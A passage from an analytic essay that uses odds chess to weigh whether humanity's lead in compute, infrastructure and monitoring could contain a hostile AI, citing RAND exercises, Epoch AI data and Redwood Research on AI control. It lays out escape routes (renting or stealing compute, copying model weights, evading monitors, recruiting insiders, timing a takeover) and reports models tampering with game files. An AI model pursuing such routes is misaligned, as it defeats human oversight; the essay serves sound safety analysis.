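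Disease also did much to defeat the Aztecs. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Restall considers disease and divisions among native peoples more important than Spanish steel. Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), gives technology more weight and argues that the Aztecs recognised how much Spanish weapons and ships mattered. Disease can't explain the Portuguese victories, since the ports of the Indian Ocean had long shared diseases with Europe. But Albuquerque also had local help, notably at Goa, and he took harbours that ships could reach rather than inland empires.

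The famous conquests are also a biased sample. About 300 Spaniards marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico eight years later. The Spanish took about two decades to conquer Yucatán, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Kokotajlo needs only to show that such takeovers can happen, and the famous conquests show that they can. They do not show how often such attempts succeed, and they are poor evidence that 500 clever people can defeat millions who remain united.

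### Room to manoeuvre, information and changing sides

The value of both numbers and skill depends on how much room there is to use them. Before his match, Shin put his chances with a two-stone handicap at below 10% if the game turned into a fight and at 60% to 70% if he could reach the endgame. The simpler board favored the side that was ahead. On a battlefield, confinement can instead favor the smaller, more skilled force. Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) pitted small armies of strong soldiers against large armies of weak ones in the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, and the strong soldiers did better on cluttered maps, where the larger army could not surround them. Experiments with two species of ants had similar results. Closing off space therefore helps the less skilled side if it removes chances for clever play, but hurts that side if it keeps most of its forces out of the fight.

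In chess and Go, both players can see all the material, but in war a commander may lack information that matters more than the size of the forces. When Atahualpa came to meet Pizarro with thousands of attendants, he didn't know that the Spaniards had seized the Aztec emperor in much the same way a decade earlier. Pizarro captured him, and the Inca army camped nearby never got the chance to fight for him.

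Chess pieces also never change sides. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece joins the captor's side and can return to play, so titotal's method of exchanging everything would not empty the board. Lanchester's formula shows how much changing sides can matter in war. If 1,000 of the 3,000 soldiers in the earlier example die before the battle, the smaller army still needs four times the effectiveness of its enemies. If those 1,000 change sides, the armies are equal and it needs no advantage. So it matters a great deal whether any of the people or machines that make up the human lead could end up working for the AI.

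## Whether compute, infrastructure and monitoring behave like chess pieces

An extra knight is a dependable advantage because both players can see where it is, only its owner can move it, it doesn't multiply (although a pawn that crosses the board can become another piece), and its owner loses it only if the opponent captures it. The computers, armies and monitoring systems that make up the human lead have some of these properties but not others, so a long list of resources under human control justifies less confidence than an equally long list of chess pieces would.

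### Who owns the machines

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. People own the computers and the power stations that supply them, so in principle they can stop the AI from thinking at all by withholding computing power, or compute. No chess piece gives a player that option, and the equivalent for titotal would have been to switch Stockfish off mid-game. Even a partial cut would help, because an AI with fewer chips must run fewer copies or spend less time on each problem, and more thinking time improved the results of people who played Leela by several hundred rating points.

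The biggest sites are hard to hide. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) from satellite images, permits and company statements. It puts the three largest at a combined 2,807 megawatts (MW) in November 2026, about three and a half times the average electricity use of San Diego. The owners and users in the table come from Epoch AI's records of individual sites.

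| Data centre | Owner | Users | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | under 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | under 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
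| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | under 824 MW | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | under 824 MW | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

About one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. There is less doubt that a few companies own most of the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around a quarter of the compute sold since 2022 to Google. A government that wanted to cut off most of the world's AI chips would therefore need the cooperation of five American companies.

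### Tenants, copies and small sites

Often one company owns the chips and another uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and Anthropic 1.19 million. Anthropic even rents compute at Colossus 1, a site owned by its competitor SpaceXAI.

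Control of compute can change hands without a fight because compute can be rented. An AI with access to money could have a sympathetic or deceived person rent servers in their own name. It could also break into servers, because a computer accepts commands from anyone with the right credentials. In chess, by contrast, a player can take away an opponent's rook only by capturing it, and the opponent always notices.

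Copying is harder still to detect or reverse. Someone who copies a model's file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never realise that a second copy is running elsewhere. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already saved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that these open models lag the best closed ones by about four months.

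A data centre need not be among the largest to be useful for running a copy of an AI. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach 100 MW and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 GW for its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 900 per megawatt. At that ratio, a site just below 100 MW could hold around 90,000. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists for early August 2024 had 80,000. The record has since doubled every seven months, so a site that would have been the world's largest two years ago is now small enough for specialists to miss.

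Governments can find out more than Epoch AI can, because they can ask electricity companies which customers draw 90 MW and chip makers whom they supplied. But some chips are smuggled into China even though export controls give the American government a strong reason to track them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves these chips out of its estimates.

A shutdown can greatly weaken an AI without removing it. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers used roughly 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each copy of an AI needs 100 H100-equivalents and owners switch off 99.9% of the total, the remaining 6,100 would still run 61 copies. Running on stolen compute, these would be a far weaker opponent than 61,000 copies backed by a large company, and people would have gained time to look for them. People would have to keep looking, because the AI could spread again from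 any copy they missed.

Withdrawing compute is also expensive, whereas a chess player never has to weigh lost income before taking a piece. OpenAI serves around a billion people from rented machines, and would cut all of them off if it shut everything down on a false alarm. Owners will want strong evidence before they act, so an AI that keeps the evidence ambiguous benefits from their caution.

### Rival owners and a shared threat

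A chess player commands all sixteen pieces on a side, but humanity's infrastructure and weapons belong to companies and states that compete with, and in some cases prepare to fight, each other. American firms own most of the largest data centres, but Alibaba runs one at Zhangbei in China, and the Emirati company G42 is building one for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. For the world's militaries to act together, as titotal envisions, their governments would first have to notice the threat, agree that an AI was behind it and trust each other not to exploit the response.

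RAND, an American policy research organisation, has rehearsed the first two of these steps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior national security officials advising the President. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.

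Smith and colleagues report that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Everyone at a chessboard can see that a queen is missing, but a government under attack may spend its first week preparing to retaliate against the wrong country.

Participants also wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States did not have one. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. This pessimism is weak evidence, because the scenario's designers chose how far the agents spread. The disagreement over blame is more informative because it came from the players themselves, but four short exercises cannot show how a real government would behave.

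Armed force is most useful against an AI whose location people know. A missile can destroy a data centre, but not a copy of the AI on another continent. The measures that would reach every copy, such as shutting down large parts of the internet or wrecking electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, would also destroy much of what people were trying to protect. This differs from chess, where a player can give up a rook for a winning attack without losing anything they need outside the game.

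Humans may also lose some control over weapons. States have strong military reasons to put AI into drones, targeting and command systems, and an AI could take control of any weapon that depends on such software. Humans would then lose the weapon and the AI would gain it, as when soldiers change sides under Lanchester's law.

Because ownership is divided, an AI that took control of one company or one government would still face the others. A chess player, by contrast, loses once the king is checkmated, even with an extra queen. The protection from divided ownership is strongest while the other companies and governments remain independent, with different software, separate power supplies and staff who can run their systems by hand. The RAND participants similarly called for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

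### What monitoring is worth

Monitoring provides information about an opponent but can't stop it by itself. Chess players have perfect monitoring in one sense, since they see every move, but titotal still lost the lead in the rook game after spotting the first threat. Seeing the board isn't enough for an amateur, who also needs to understand what each move is for.

The people who monitor AI systems have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Suppose a company's AI agents take ten million actions a day, ten of which belong to an attack, and an automatic monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor then produces about 10,000 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 100 full-time reviewers, which a large developer could afford. Recognising the real alarms is harder.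 If the harmful action is one line in a program that no one at the company fully understands, the reviewer may approve it.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give a reason to hope that reviewers could keep up. Checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker. They point out that people took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, yet universities teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than the ancient Greeks'.

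This kind of checking works well for a mathematical proof, where a small program can confirm each step, but less well for a research plan or a large body of code, because nobody has a complete definition of a correct answer. The post about LeelaPieceOdds raised the same difficulty for AI control. Barak and Edelman's point is strongest where people can write down in advance what they want, and an attacker would have good reason to target tasks where they can't.

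Monitoring also lacks most of the properties of a chess piece. It works best when the AI doesn't know how it operates, so making it visible to both sides, as chess pieces are, would reduce its value. An intruder who controls the logs can falsify its reports. People can also lose it without any obvious sign, because an AI that learns what sets off the alarm can avoid doing that. In the humans' favour, monitoring software is easy to copy, and if one company shares a detector it has developed, the others can be protected within days.

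The RAND participants noted that the government could see little of an AI's behaviour directly and would need the owners of the affected networks to share information. AI expertise is also concentrated in private companies. The people with the authority to order a shutdown may therefore depend on reports from firms that would lose money from it.

### Giving up the lead through ordinary work

So far humans have given up most of their lead voluntarily, by assigning AI systems work that needs access. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

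Anthropic reported these figures about its own product and used its own models to rate the research work. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. A model that writes most of the code may also not make most of the decisions, since a human may have specified what the code should do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that the company has a system that can complete well-defined research tasks of a few days, but adds that "people still set our research priorities". According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

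Even with these qualifications, the change in Anthropic's research figure took six months. Each task given to the AI comes with some access to code, internal documents or the clusters on which the next model will train. The company still owns these and can revoke the access in an afternoon. Revoking access becomes harder once the company's own engineers no longer know how the software works, because they would then need the AI's help to take over its work.

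Companies have good reasons to keep letting AI write code. A firm that insists on human authors for all its code will probably fall behind one that doesn't, and it will have less money for chips and staff. Chess players have no similar incentive to let an opponent use their pieces. Humans could therefore lose much of their lead before any conflict starts, even while they still legally own all the resources.

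Handing work to AI can also strengthen the human side. Barak and Edelman expect AI tools to help people write far more software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security, which would protect against human criminals as well as hostile AIs. Whether a given handover helps or hurts depends on whether the AI doing the work is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy AI would be building the defences meant to stop it.

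Owners cannot always limit an AI agent's access to what they intended. On several occasions in 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorization. RAND wrote in July that the risk of AI misbehaving, from minor mistakes to physical disruption, would become a "new baseline feature" of business and national life. If RAND is right, people will get used to frequent small incidents and may mistake the early stages of a serious attack for another one.

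### Secrecy, speed and the choice of moment

Chess has rules that protect the side with more material, and most of them have no counterpart in a conflict with an AI. Players can hide their intentions but must make every move in public, whereas actions on a computer network can stay secret. This mostly favours the AI, which would work inside systems that people only partly understand. But humans can also stage a false opportunity, such as an apparently unguarded server, and watch whether the AI takes it. An AI that cannot tell these tests from real opportunities has to treat every opportunity as a possible trap.

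Chess players also take turns, so even a slow player can respond to each move before the opponent makes another. An AI can take thousands of actions before a committee can meet, and it can run many copies at once. The lack of turns favours the AI in anything that happens entirely on computers, but it matters much less for steps that depend on the physical world. Building a chip factory takes years, and an AI that needs one would have to keep its plans secret, or keep people cooperating, throughout.

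The largest difference from odds chess may be that a hostile AI could choose when the contest starts. A game of odds chess begins with the full handicap in place. The AI could behave well for years while companies gave it more work, access and machines, and begin the contest only when the handicap had become small.

But waiting is risky for an AI, because developers regularly replace their models and a successor may have different goals. An AI that doesn't know how to pass its goals to the next model has a reason to act early, while humans still hold most of their lead. Delay also gives researchers more time to find out what the AI wants. Humans can also act first, because they can switch a system off without proof that it is plotting. So timing favours a patient AI that is confident of surviving, but it favours humans if the AI expects to be replaced within months.

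### Resources that grow and people who change sides

Total material almost always falls during a chess game, but real-world resources can grow very quickly, and people are now adding mostly AI hardware. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. At a doubling every seven months, the largest data centre becomes about 3.3 times larger each year. This growth favours whoever controls the new machines when a conflict begins. Until then, it increases both what humans own and the number of places where an AI could run.

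Barak and Edelman argue that if AI systems improve mainly because developers give them more chips and data, an AI cannot become vastly more capable just by rewriting its own code. It would need more hardware, and people would have to supply it or fail to notice its theft. This limit helps humans, but the argument is weaker if software can still improve a lot, since the same chips would then support a more capable AI.

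Epoch AI observes that the top developers do not use much of the world's AI compute, although their share may grow quickly. Humans could use some of the rest to defend themselves, and an AI could try to spread into it.

An AI might persuade a person with access to a data centre to change sides, which cannot happen with a chess piece. In 2022, Barak and Edelman doubted that extra intelligence would help much with this, comparing it to getting a dog to give up a bone, at which a brilliant person is hardly better than an average one. More recent evidence counts against their view. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, a donation is a small and respectable request, and a guard who expects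 manipulation may be much harder to persuade.

An attacker needs only one insider, so even a low success rate could be enough. If 1,000 people have useful access and each has a 0.5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The calculation changes completely if people report failed attempts. Suppose one refusal in ten leads to a report and the first report exposes the plan. On each approach, the chance of success is 0.5% and the chance of exposure is 0.1 × 99.5%, or 9.95%. The AI then recruits someone before exposure with probability

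0.5 / (0.5 + 9.95) ≈ 0.05.

Persuasion favours the AI, but a workplace where people report odd requests can remove most of that advantage. The figures assume that each person decides independently and that somebody acts on the first report. An AI that could tell in advance who was likely to agree would do considerably better.

Chess players also cannot change the game. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko et al., 2025) reports that some AI models, when told to beat a strong chess engine, tampered with the files that stored the game instead of playing it out. Real conflict has no complete list of legal moves, so the side that is better at finding unexpected moves has the advantage, and a sufficiently capable AI would usually be that side.

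Humans have powers over an AI that a chess player doesn't have over an opponent. They decide whether to build it, how to train it and what it can access, and they can retrain or delete it. These powers are strongest before a system is in wide use. Afterwards, people may have to undo years of dependence on the system to use them.

### Chaos, single attempts and other AIs

Barak and Edelman's main argument is that superior intelligence helps less as plans get longer. Chess is orderly enough for a machine to look many moves ahead, but the real world contains billions of people whose actions are hard to predict, and small early errors grow. If the errors in a forecast doubled every two days, an AI that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because errors grow a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

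Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish data on men's cognitive scores by occupation. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. If long-term strategy depended mainly on processing information, they would expect top executives to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

The comparison covers only the human range, and boards choose executives for connections and temperament as well as judgement. It is also weak evidence about an AI that can run thousands of copies or read every document in a company. The argument from chaos is better, but chaos limits detailed prediction more than it limits success. A sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage by correcting course along the way. An AI could pursue a simple aim the same way, such as gaining a little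 more access whenever it could. Chaos therefore helps humans most against an elaborate secret plan in which every step has to work.

An AI might also have only one chance to seize power. Leela can lose ten thousand games and start the next with a full clock, but an AI that tries and fails may be deleted, and it cannot rehearse against real governments. This difference favours humans more than almost any other, because a cautious AI would hold back unless its chances were very good.

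However, the protection applies to each system separately, and developers will build many. If 20 AIs each made one independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice, people would learn from early failures and make later attempts harder. They would learn less if they didn't recognise those failures as attempts, which is more likely if misbehaviour has become routine.

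Humans could also use AI against a hostile AI. Barak and Edelman think an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people who have powerful AI tools with only short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other led by a human with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage, because the human-led firm would have nearly all the same technical skill and intelligence helps least with long-range strategy.

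For this to work, short-term tools must remain almost as capable as systems that pursue goals over months or years. Barak and Edelman noted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, had succeeded mostly in games. It has since become a standard way to train AI agents, and companies now want agents that can manage long projects by themselves. Judging by Anthropic's figure for research that Claude leads, developers seem to be moving away from the arrangement Barak and Edelman hoped for.

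AI helpers must also stay on the human side. Extra chess pieces would be of little use if they might obey either player. Copies of a hostile model would probably share the fault that made it hostile, and they might recognise and help each other. Models from separate developers, with different training and limited access to one another, would be safer allies, though developers that use the same data and research may build models with the same faults.

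## Why the odds engines counsel caution, premise by premise

Anyone who believes that the human lead is large enough has estimated how much AI capability it offsets, even if they never put a number on it. The history of odds chess gives a reason to distrust such estimates. The argument has four premises:

1. What a handicap is worth depends on how the stronger side plays, as well as on its general skill.
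2. People who measured the worth of a missing piece with engines that nobody had built for odds games got too high a figure.
3. Experts did not foresee how much lower the figure would be against an engine built for the purpose.
4. Estimates of what the human lead is worth rest on AIs that nobody has built for a contest with humanity.

If all four premises are true, estimates of the human lead should carry a wide margin of error, with more of it on the low side. This doesn't mean humans would lose, because an unreliable estimate can still be right.

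### The same handicap against different engines

The first premise has the best support. VnExpress describes Leela as about as strong as Stockfish when both have all their pieces, so general skill cannot explain why an extra queen helps so much less against the odds-trained Leela than against Stockfish. Similarly, at knight odds, Leela lost to one grandmaster and nine months later beat another with almost the same rating.

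Sceptics answer that a large enough handicap will beat the engine however it plays. Leela loses to near-beginners when it starts without its bishops and knights, and a grandmaster with an extra knight beat it in classical chess. Late in that match, according to VnExpress, Leela could have forced a draw by repeated checks but chose a weaker move to play for a win, and could not overcome its shortage of pieces.

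Sceptics also don't expect the limit to move much further. In *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat top humans?* (October 2025), Blass guessed that the best players would break even in classical chess at a handicap between two pawns and a knight. Another forum member thought an engine would lose at anything more than a knight, however strong it became. But according to Blass, the Leela developers believe a future version could beat top players at rook odds. Gillen, who wrote *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suspects that the engine has moderate room to improve. It could search more deeply, or study an opponent's past games and aim for the mistakes that player tends to make.

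There is certainly a limit to the handicap that greater skill can overcome, which is consistent with the argument for caution. A chess player can find the limit by adding or removing one pawn at a time and playing again, but nobody can run repeated contests between humanity and a hostile AI to find out how large a lead humanity needs.

### Estimates that were too high, and some that were not

titotal's games are the clearest case for the second premise. They implied that a queen offset more than 2,300 rating points even on the most cautious reading, and the figure against Leela is far lower.

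But not every early estimate was wrong in this direction. The rule of 200 points per pawn undervalued a knight in the grandmasters' matches against Komodo. In Blass's thread, a forum member quotes an older table from the chess program Aquarium that values a missing knight at 800 points and a missing rook at 1,250. These values look reasonable for slow games. If the engine's rating is 3500 to 3600 and Kaufman's classical break-even ratings are right, a knight offsets 900 to 1,000 points and a rook 1,100 to 1,200. In blitz against elite grandmasters, a rook offsets only about 590 to 690 points, so the table's value is about double what it should be.

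The premise should therefore be narrower. Errors in rating arithmetic can overstate or understate a handicap's value, but using an unprepared engine can only overstate it, which is why gwern called titotal's results lower bounds on what a machine could do.

### What the experts expected

Kaufman is a good witness for the third premise because he had worked on engines and handicaps for years. In December 2025, he wrote for Leela Chess Zero that he did not think anyone had imagined two years earlier that the bots would beat grandmasters by large margins in rapid games at rook odds. Earlier in 2025, he had said that the queen-odds bot already exceeded what he and most computer chess experts had thought possible. According to Kaufman, nineteenth-century masters generally considered a rook the most they could give an experienced club player, and gave a queen only to novices.

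Players were surprised too. Kaufman reports that Nakamura did not expect to lose his match at rook odds, although he had already lost badly to the same family of bots at knight odds. One participant in a LessWrong discussion guessed that people would reliably beat an engine at queen odds even if training it had cost trillions of dollars. Volunteers built an engine that beats most people at those odds in blitz, and Kaufman ran it on his home computer.

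This evidence has weaknesses. Nobody collected forecasts before the engines appeared, so most of what we know about expert expectations comes from people's later recollections. Kaufman chooses the bots' networks and settings, which gives him some reason to present their progress as astonishing. Also, lc and gwern had foreseen at least the direction of the change.

But an estimate depends on the size of the change, and Kaufman changed his view of that within a year. In April 2025 he could not see how the queen-odds bot would gain more than another 100 points unless somebody had a brilliant new idea. By December he expected the odds bots to improve much faster than engines can in ordinary chess, mainly because of recent progress with the search. People who estimate the worth of the human lead lack the centuries of odds games that chess experts can study, and they can't test a new idea the same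 evening, as chess experts can.

### An opponent that cannot rehearse

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Developers train today's AIs to write code, answer questions and complete office work. How easily people contain these systems is weak evidence about one that has practiced escaping, just as Stockfish's results were weak evidence about Leela's. But the comparison assumes that a hostile AI would have relevant practice, as Leela did, and it may not.

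Leela could practise against imitation humans and lose any number of games, whereas a hostile AI has no record of failed takeovers to learn from. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists this lack of practice among the AI's main disadvantages. Even an AI that fails unnoticed may be unable to remember what went wrong. Kaufman thinks that methods like Leela's could be misused outside chess, but that data on which tricks work on people in ordinary life is much harder to get. He still expects such misuse to become a problem eventually.

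The objection is a good one, but it is weaker than it seems, because Leela's networks did not practise against real people either, and what they learned still worked on grandmasters. Language models already imitate human writing in great detail, and developers train AI agents in simulated offices and computer networks. An agent that learns to negotiate, find security flaws or keep a long project going has learned part of what it would need, though nobody intended that. The eventual opponent could be less prepared than Leela and still much better prepared than the systems used for present estimates.

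Humans also improve with practice. Blass argues that if top players scored 50% at some handicap, they would learn from the experience and do better in a rematch. Jeffery Xiong's result supports this, since he won the queen-for-knight challenge run by Leela Chess Zero after a bad start. But he would have lost if only his first day had counted, even though he had the same extra material and talent that day.

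People can rehearse for a conflict with an AI by running emergency exercises and testing safeguards against models deliberately made hostile. This helps most if the practice opponent resembles the real one. Someone who learned to win at queen odds by trading pieces against Stockfish would find that Leela often avoids the trades.

The last objection is that chess results may not apply to AI at all. A chessboard has 64 squares and fixed rules, while the human lead includes guards who can take bribes and servers that an intruder can rent. Anyone who accepts this objection should reject the ratings and the percentages. Much of the argument survives, though, because testing a defence against an unprepared attacker can mislead outside chess too. A bank would make the same mistake if it tested its vault only against people who had never opened a safe. The objection also applies equally to titotal's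 win with an extra queen, so if no chess result transfers, the optimist loses evidence too, and the estimate is no more certain than before.

### What an overestimate costs

An invented example shows how much can depend on the error. Suppose an AI is 800 rating points more capable than the people opposing it, and those people believe their lead is worth 1,200 points. They are then effectively 400 points ahead, and the Elo formula gives them an expected score of 91%. If the lead is really worth 600 points, they are 200 points behind:

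expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 0.24

| Real worth of the lead (invented) | Human side's advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | +1,000 | 99.7% |
| 1,200 | +400 | 91% |
| 1,000 | +200 | 76% |
| 800 | 0 | 50% |
| 600 | −200 | 24% |
| 400 | −400 | 9% |

An overestimate by a factor of two is plausible, since the queen's apparent value fell by more than half between titotal's games and the blitz results against Leela. Part of that fall came from differences in ratings and time controls rather than the engine, but the example does not depend on the exact factor.

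Uncertainty hurts the side that thinks it is ahead even when the error is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the lead might be worth 600, 1,200 or 1,800 points, with equal probability. The average is still 1,200, but the average of the three expected scores is

(0.24 + 0.91 + 0.997) / 3 ≈ 0.72.

If the lead is larger than expected, the human side's chance of winning rises by only about 9 percentage points, because it was already likely to win, but if the lead is smaller by the same amount, that chance falls by 67 points. Someone who uses only the best estimate of 1,200 would therefore put the risk of defeat at 9% when it should be 28%.

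### A hundred attempts

Even a large advantage can fail if the contest happens often enough. Suppose the safeguards stop each attempt by an AI to escape with a probability of 99%, and that 100 attempts are independent of one another. The probability that the safeguards stop all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To have a 99% chance of stopping all 100, they would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.99%.

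A member of Blass's forum thread made the same calculation from the engine's side, for an engine that starts so far behind that it wins only 2% of its games. It has an 18% chance of winning at least once in ten games and an 87% chance in a hundred. He warned that this assumes independent games, with no learning. He also said that a tired human would do worse, so the two should play no more than one or two games a day.

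Independence matters even more in the AI case. Suppose the 1% is instead the probability that the safeguards have a single flaw which every AI would find. Then the chance of stopping all of a hundred attempts is 99%, the same as for one. Real attempts would probably be partly independent, because different AIs would share some knowledge and face many of the same defences.

What people do after a failed attempt can matter even more, as it did for an AI trying to recruit an insider. If they notice half of all failures and shut everything down the first time, the AI's chance of ever succeeding is about 2%, compared with 63% over a hundred attempts that nobody acts on. This is why Redwood Research counts catching an AI in the act as a success for the defenders, arguing that clear evidence makes a shutdown far more likely. If the developer instead deletes the AI it caught and trains a similar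 one, the attempts continue.

### Why the human lead has no real Elo rating

The 800 and 1,200 points above are invented, and nobody knows how to replace them with measurements. An Elo rating summarises the results of many games among many players under the same rules. A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a short story about a vain chess player, explains that the rating isn't a quantity inside anyone's brain. The rating is useful because chess results are mostly transitive, meaning that if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carl, Ann will usually beat Carl.

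Humanity has never faced a hostile and highly capable AI, so there are no results from which to calculate ratings. Even if there were, a single rating for each player might not fit them, because a player can beat a strong opponent and still lose to a weaker one. In Go, the program that Wang and colleagues trained to attack KataGo beat it in nearly every game at first, but lost to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat.

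An engine's rating also doesn't show its specific weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a blocked position in which White has extra rooks that can never break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until its search nears the move at which the rules end the game. Stockfish still beats every human. The post concludes that an AI could likewise defeat people in a struggle for control while still being worse than them at some tasks. Knowing that such weaknesses exist gives humans little protection unless they can steer the contest towards one.

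In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) computed Elo ratings for AI overseers and the AIs they were supposed to keep in check, and the outcome depended heavily on the game they played. A single figure for the human lead would have to average over contests as different as spotting a hidden flaw in a program and judging a debate. The formula is useful here only for showing how quickly a comfortable advantage disappears if it is overvalued.

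### The case for a temporary lead

Supporters of AI control avoid much of this argument because they don't claim that the human lead would be enough against every AI. Redwood Research says that AI control won't work for arbitrarily powerful systems, and that developers will eventually need AIs that don't want to subvert them.

Redwood Research's case depends on the order in which three capabilities arrive. An AI becomes dangerous when it could cause a catastrophe if nobody took precautions. It becomes useful when it can greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by making safety research much faster. It becomes uncontrollable when no practical precautions would contain it. Redwood expects the first two to arrive at about the same time and the third to arrive later. Between those points, humans would get valuable work from an AI that might be hostile but was too weak to escape.

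The interval can be short. In Redwood Research's example, a developer spends three months setting up safeguards, then uses AI to speed up research thirtyfold. Work that would have taken 30 years takes one year, for a total of 15 months. An AI that sped up research three-thousandfold would finish the work in a few days, but the developer would still need three months to set up safeguards. Waiting for the far more dangerous system would therefore save only about a year. Redwood Research thinks the leading developers would by default have one to three years before others built AIs that posed a large risk, so 15 months could be short enough.

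This plan also answers part of the fourth premise. Redwood Research wants a team of people to attack the safeguards with the same AI the developer intends to use, training it for each attack they think of. This is like training a chess engine for odds games before relying on the handicap, so the developer's estimate would be based on a prepared opponent.

Even so, if the tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI (one that hides its aims while working to gain power) below 1%, Redwood Research would treat the real chance as more like 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed the best attack or misjudged what the AI can do. So people who are optimistic about control already allow for a real risk at least five times the test result, and perhaps more than twenty times.

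Other writers doubt that the interval will last. *The Problem* argues that AIs in board games spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before leaving them far behind. Go fits this description. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and by January 2017 a later version had won 60 online games in a row, many against the world's best. Chess is a poor fit, because world champions were still drawing matches with leading programs in 2002 and 2003, years after Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997. The interval could therefore be about a year or considerably longer. Redwood Research itself warns that AI might go from useful to uncontrollable in less than a year if a developer makes it more powerful as fast as possible.

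People also have to use a temporary lead to achieve something lasting. *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk* points out that control will by default fail as AIs become more competent, unless people use the controlled AIs to solve alignment or to complete some specific task that lets people control much smarter AIs. In the discussion of *Anti slop interventions*, one participant describes this approach as creeping forward in the hope that AIs learn to solve alignment before the safeguards break down.

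### Whether humans can check the research

Gillen's doubts about control are more about this research than about escape, because he expects people to struggle to tell good work from work that only looks good. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* agrees that the real disagreement is about alignment, and asks what people could achieve with a controlled AI.

Developers want AI to do alignment research that they don't know how to do themselves. If they reward the AI for work that they find convincing, it may learn to repeat their mistakes persuasively. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* calls this worry "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Developers have the advantage of only having to grade the research, not produce it, but that advantage may be small. In the post's example,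 Yudkowsky and another leading researcher, Paul Christiano, had both published their arguments at length, but in 2021 readers were still confused about their disagreements and could not settle who was right.

Slow checking would lengthen the timetable in Redwood Research's arithmetic. Suppose, as another invented example, that people spend six of the 30 years of research checking results, and that AI cannot speed this part up. The other 24 years of work shrink to about ten months and the setup takes three months, so the total is roughly seven years instead of 15 months. That is well beyond the one to three years the leading developers might have. A thousandfold faster AI would hardly help, because people would still need six years for the checking. The delay would be much shorter in areas where a computer can confirm the answer.

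In a comment on *The case against AI control research*, Wentworth says that he expects scheming by early transformative AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, that Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research expects the opposite, and that they have not yet debated it. Gillen thinks there is already plenty of evidence about whether people can check such research, but that people can easily twist it to fit several worldviews. Another commenter on his post thinks there are too few data points, so people fall back on what they already believed.
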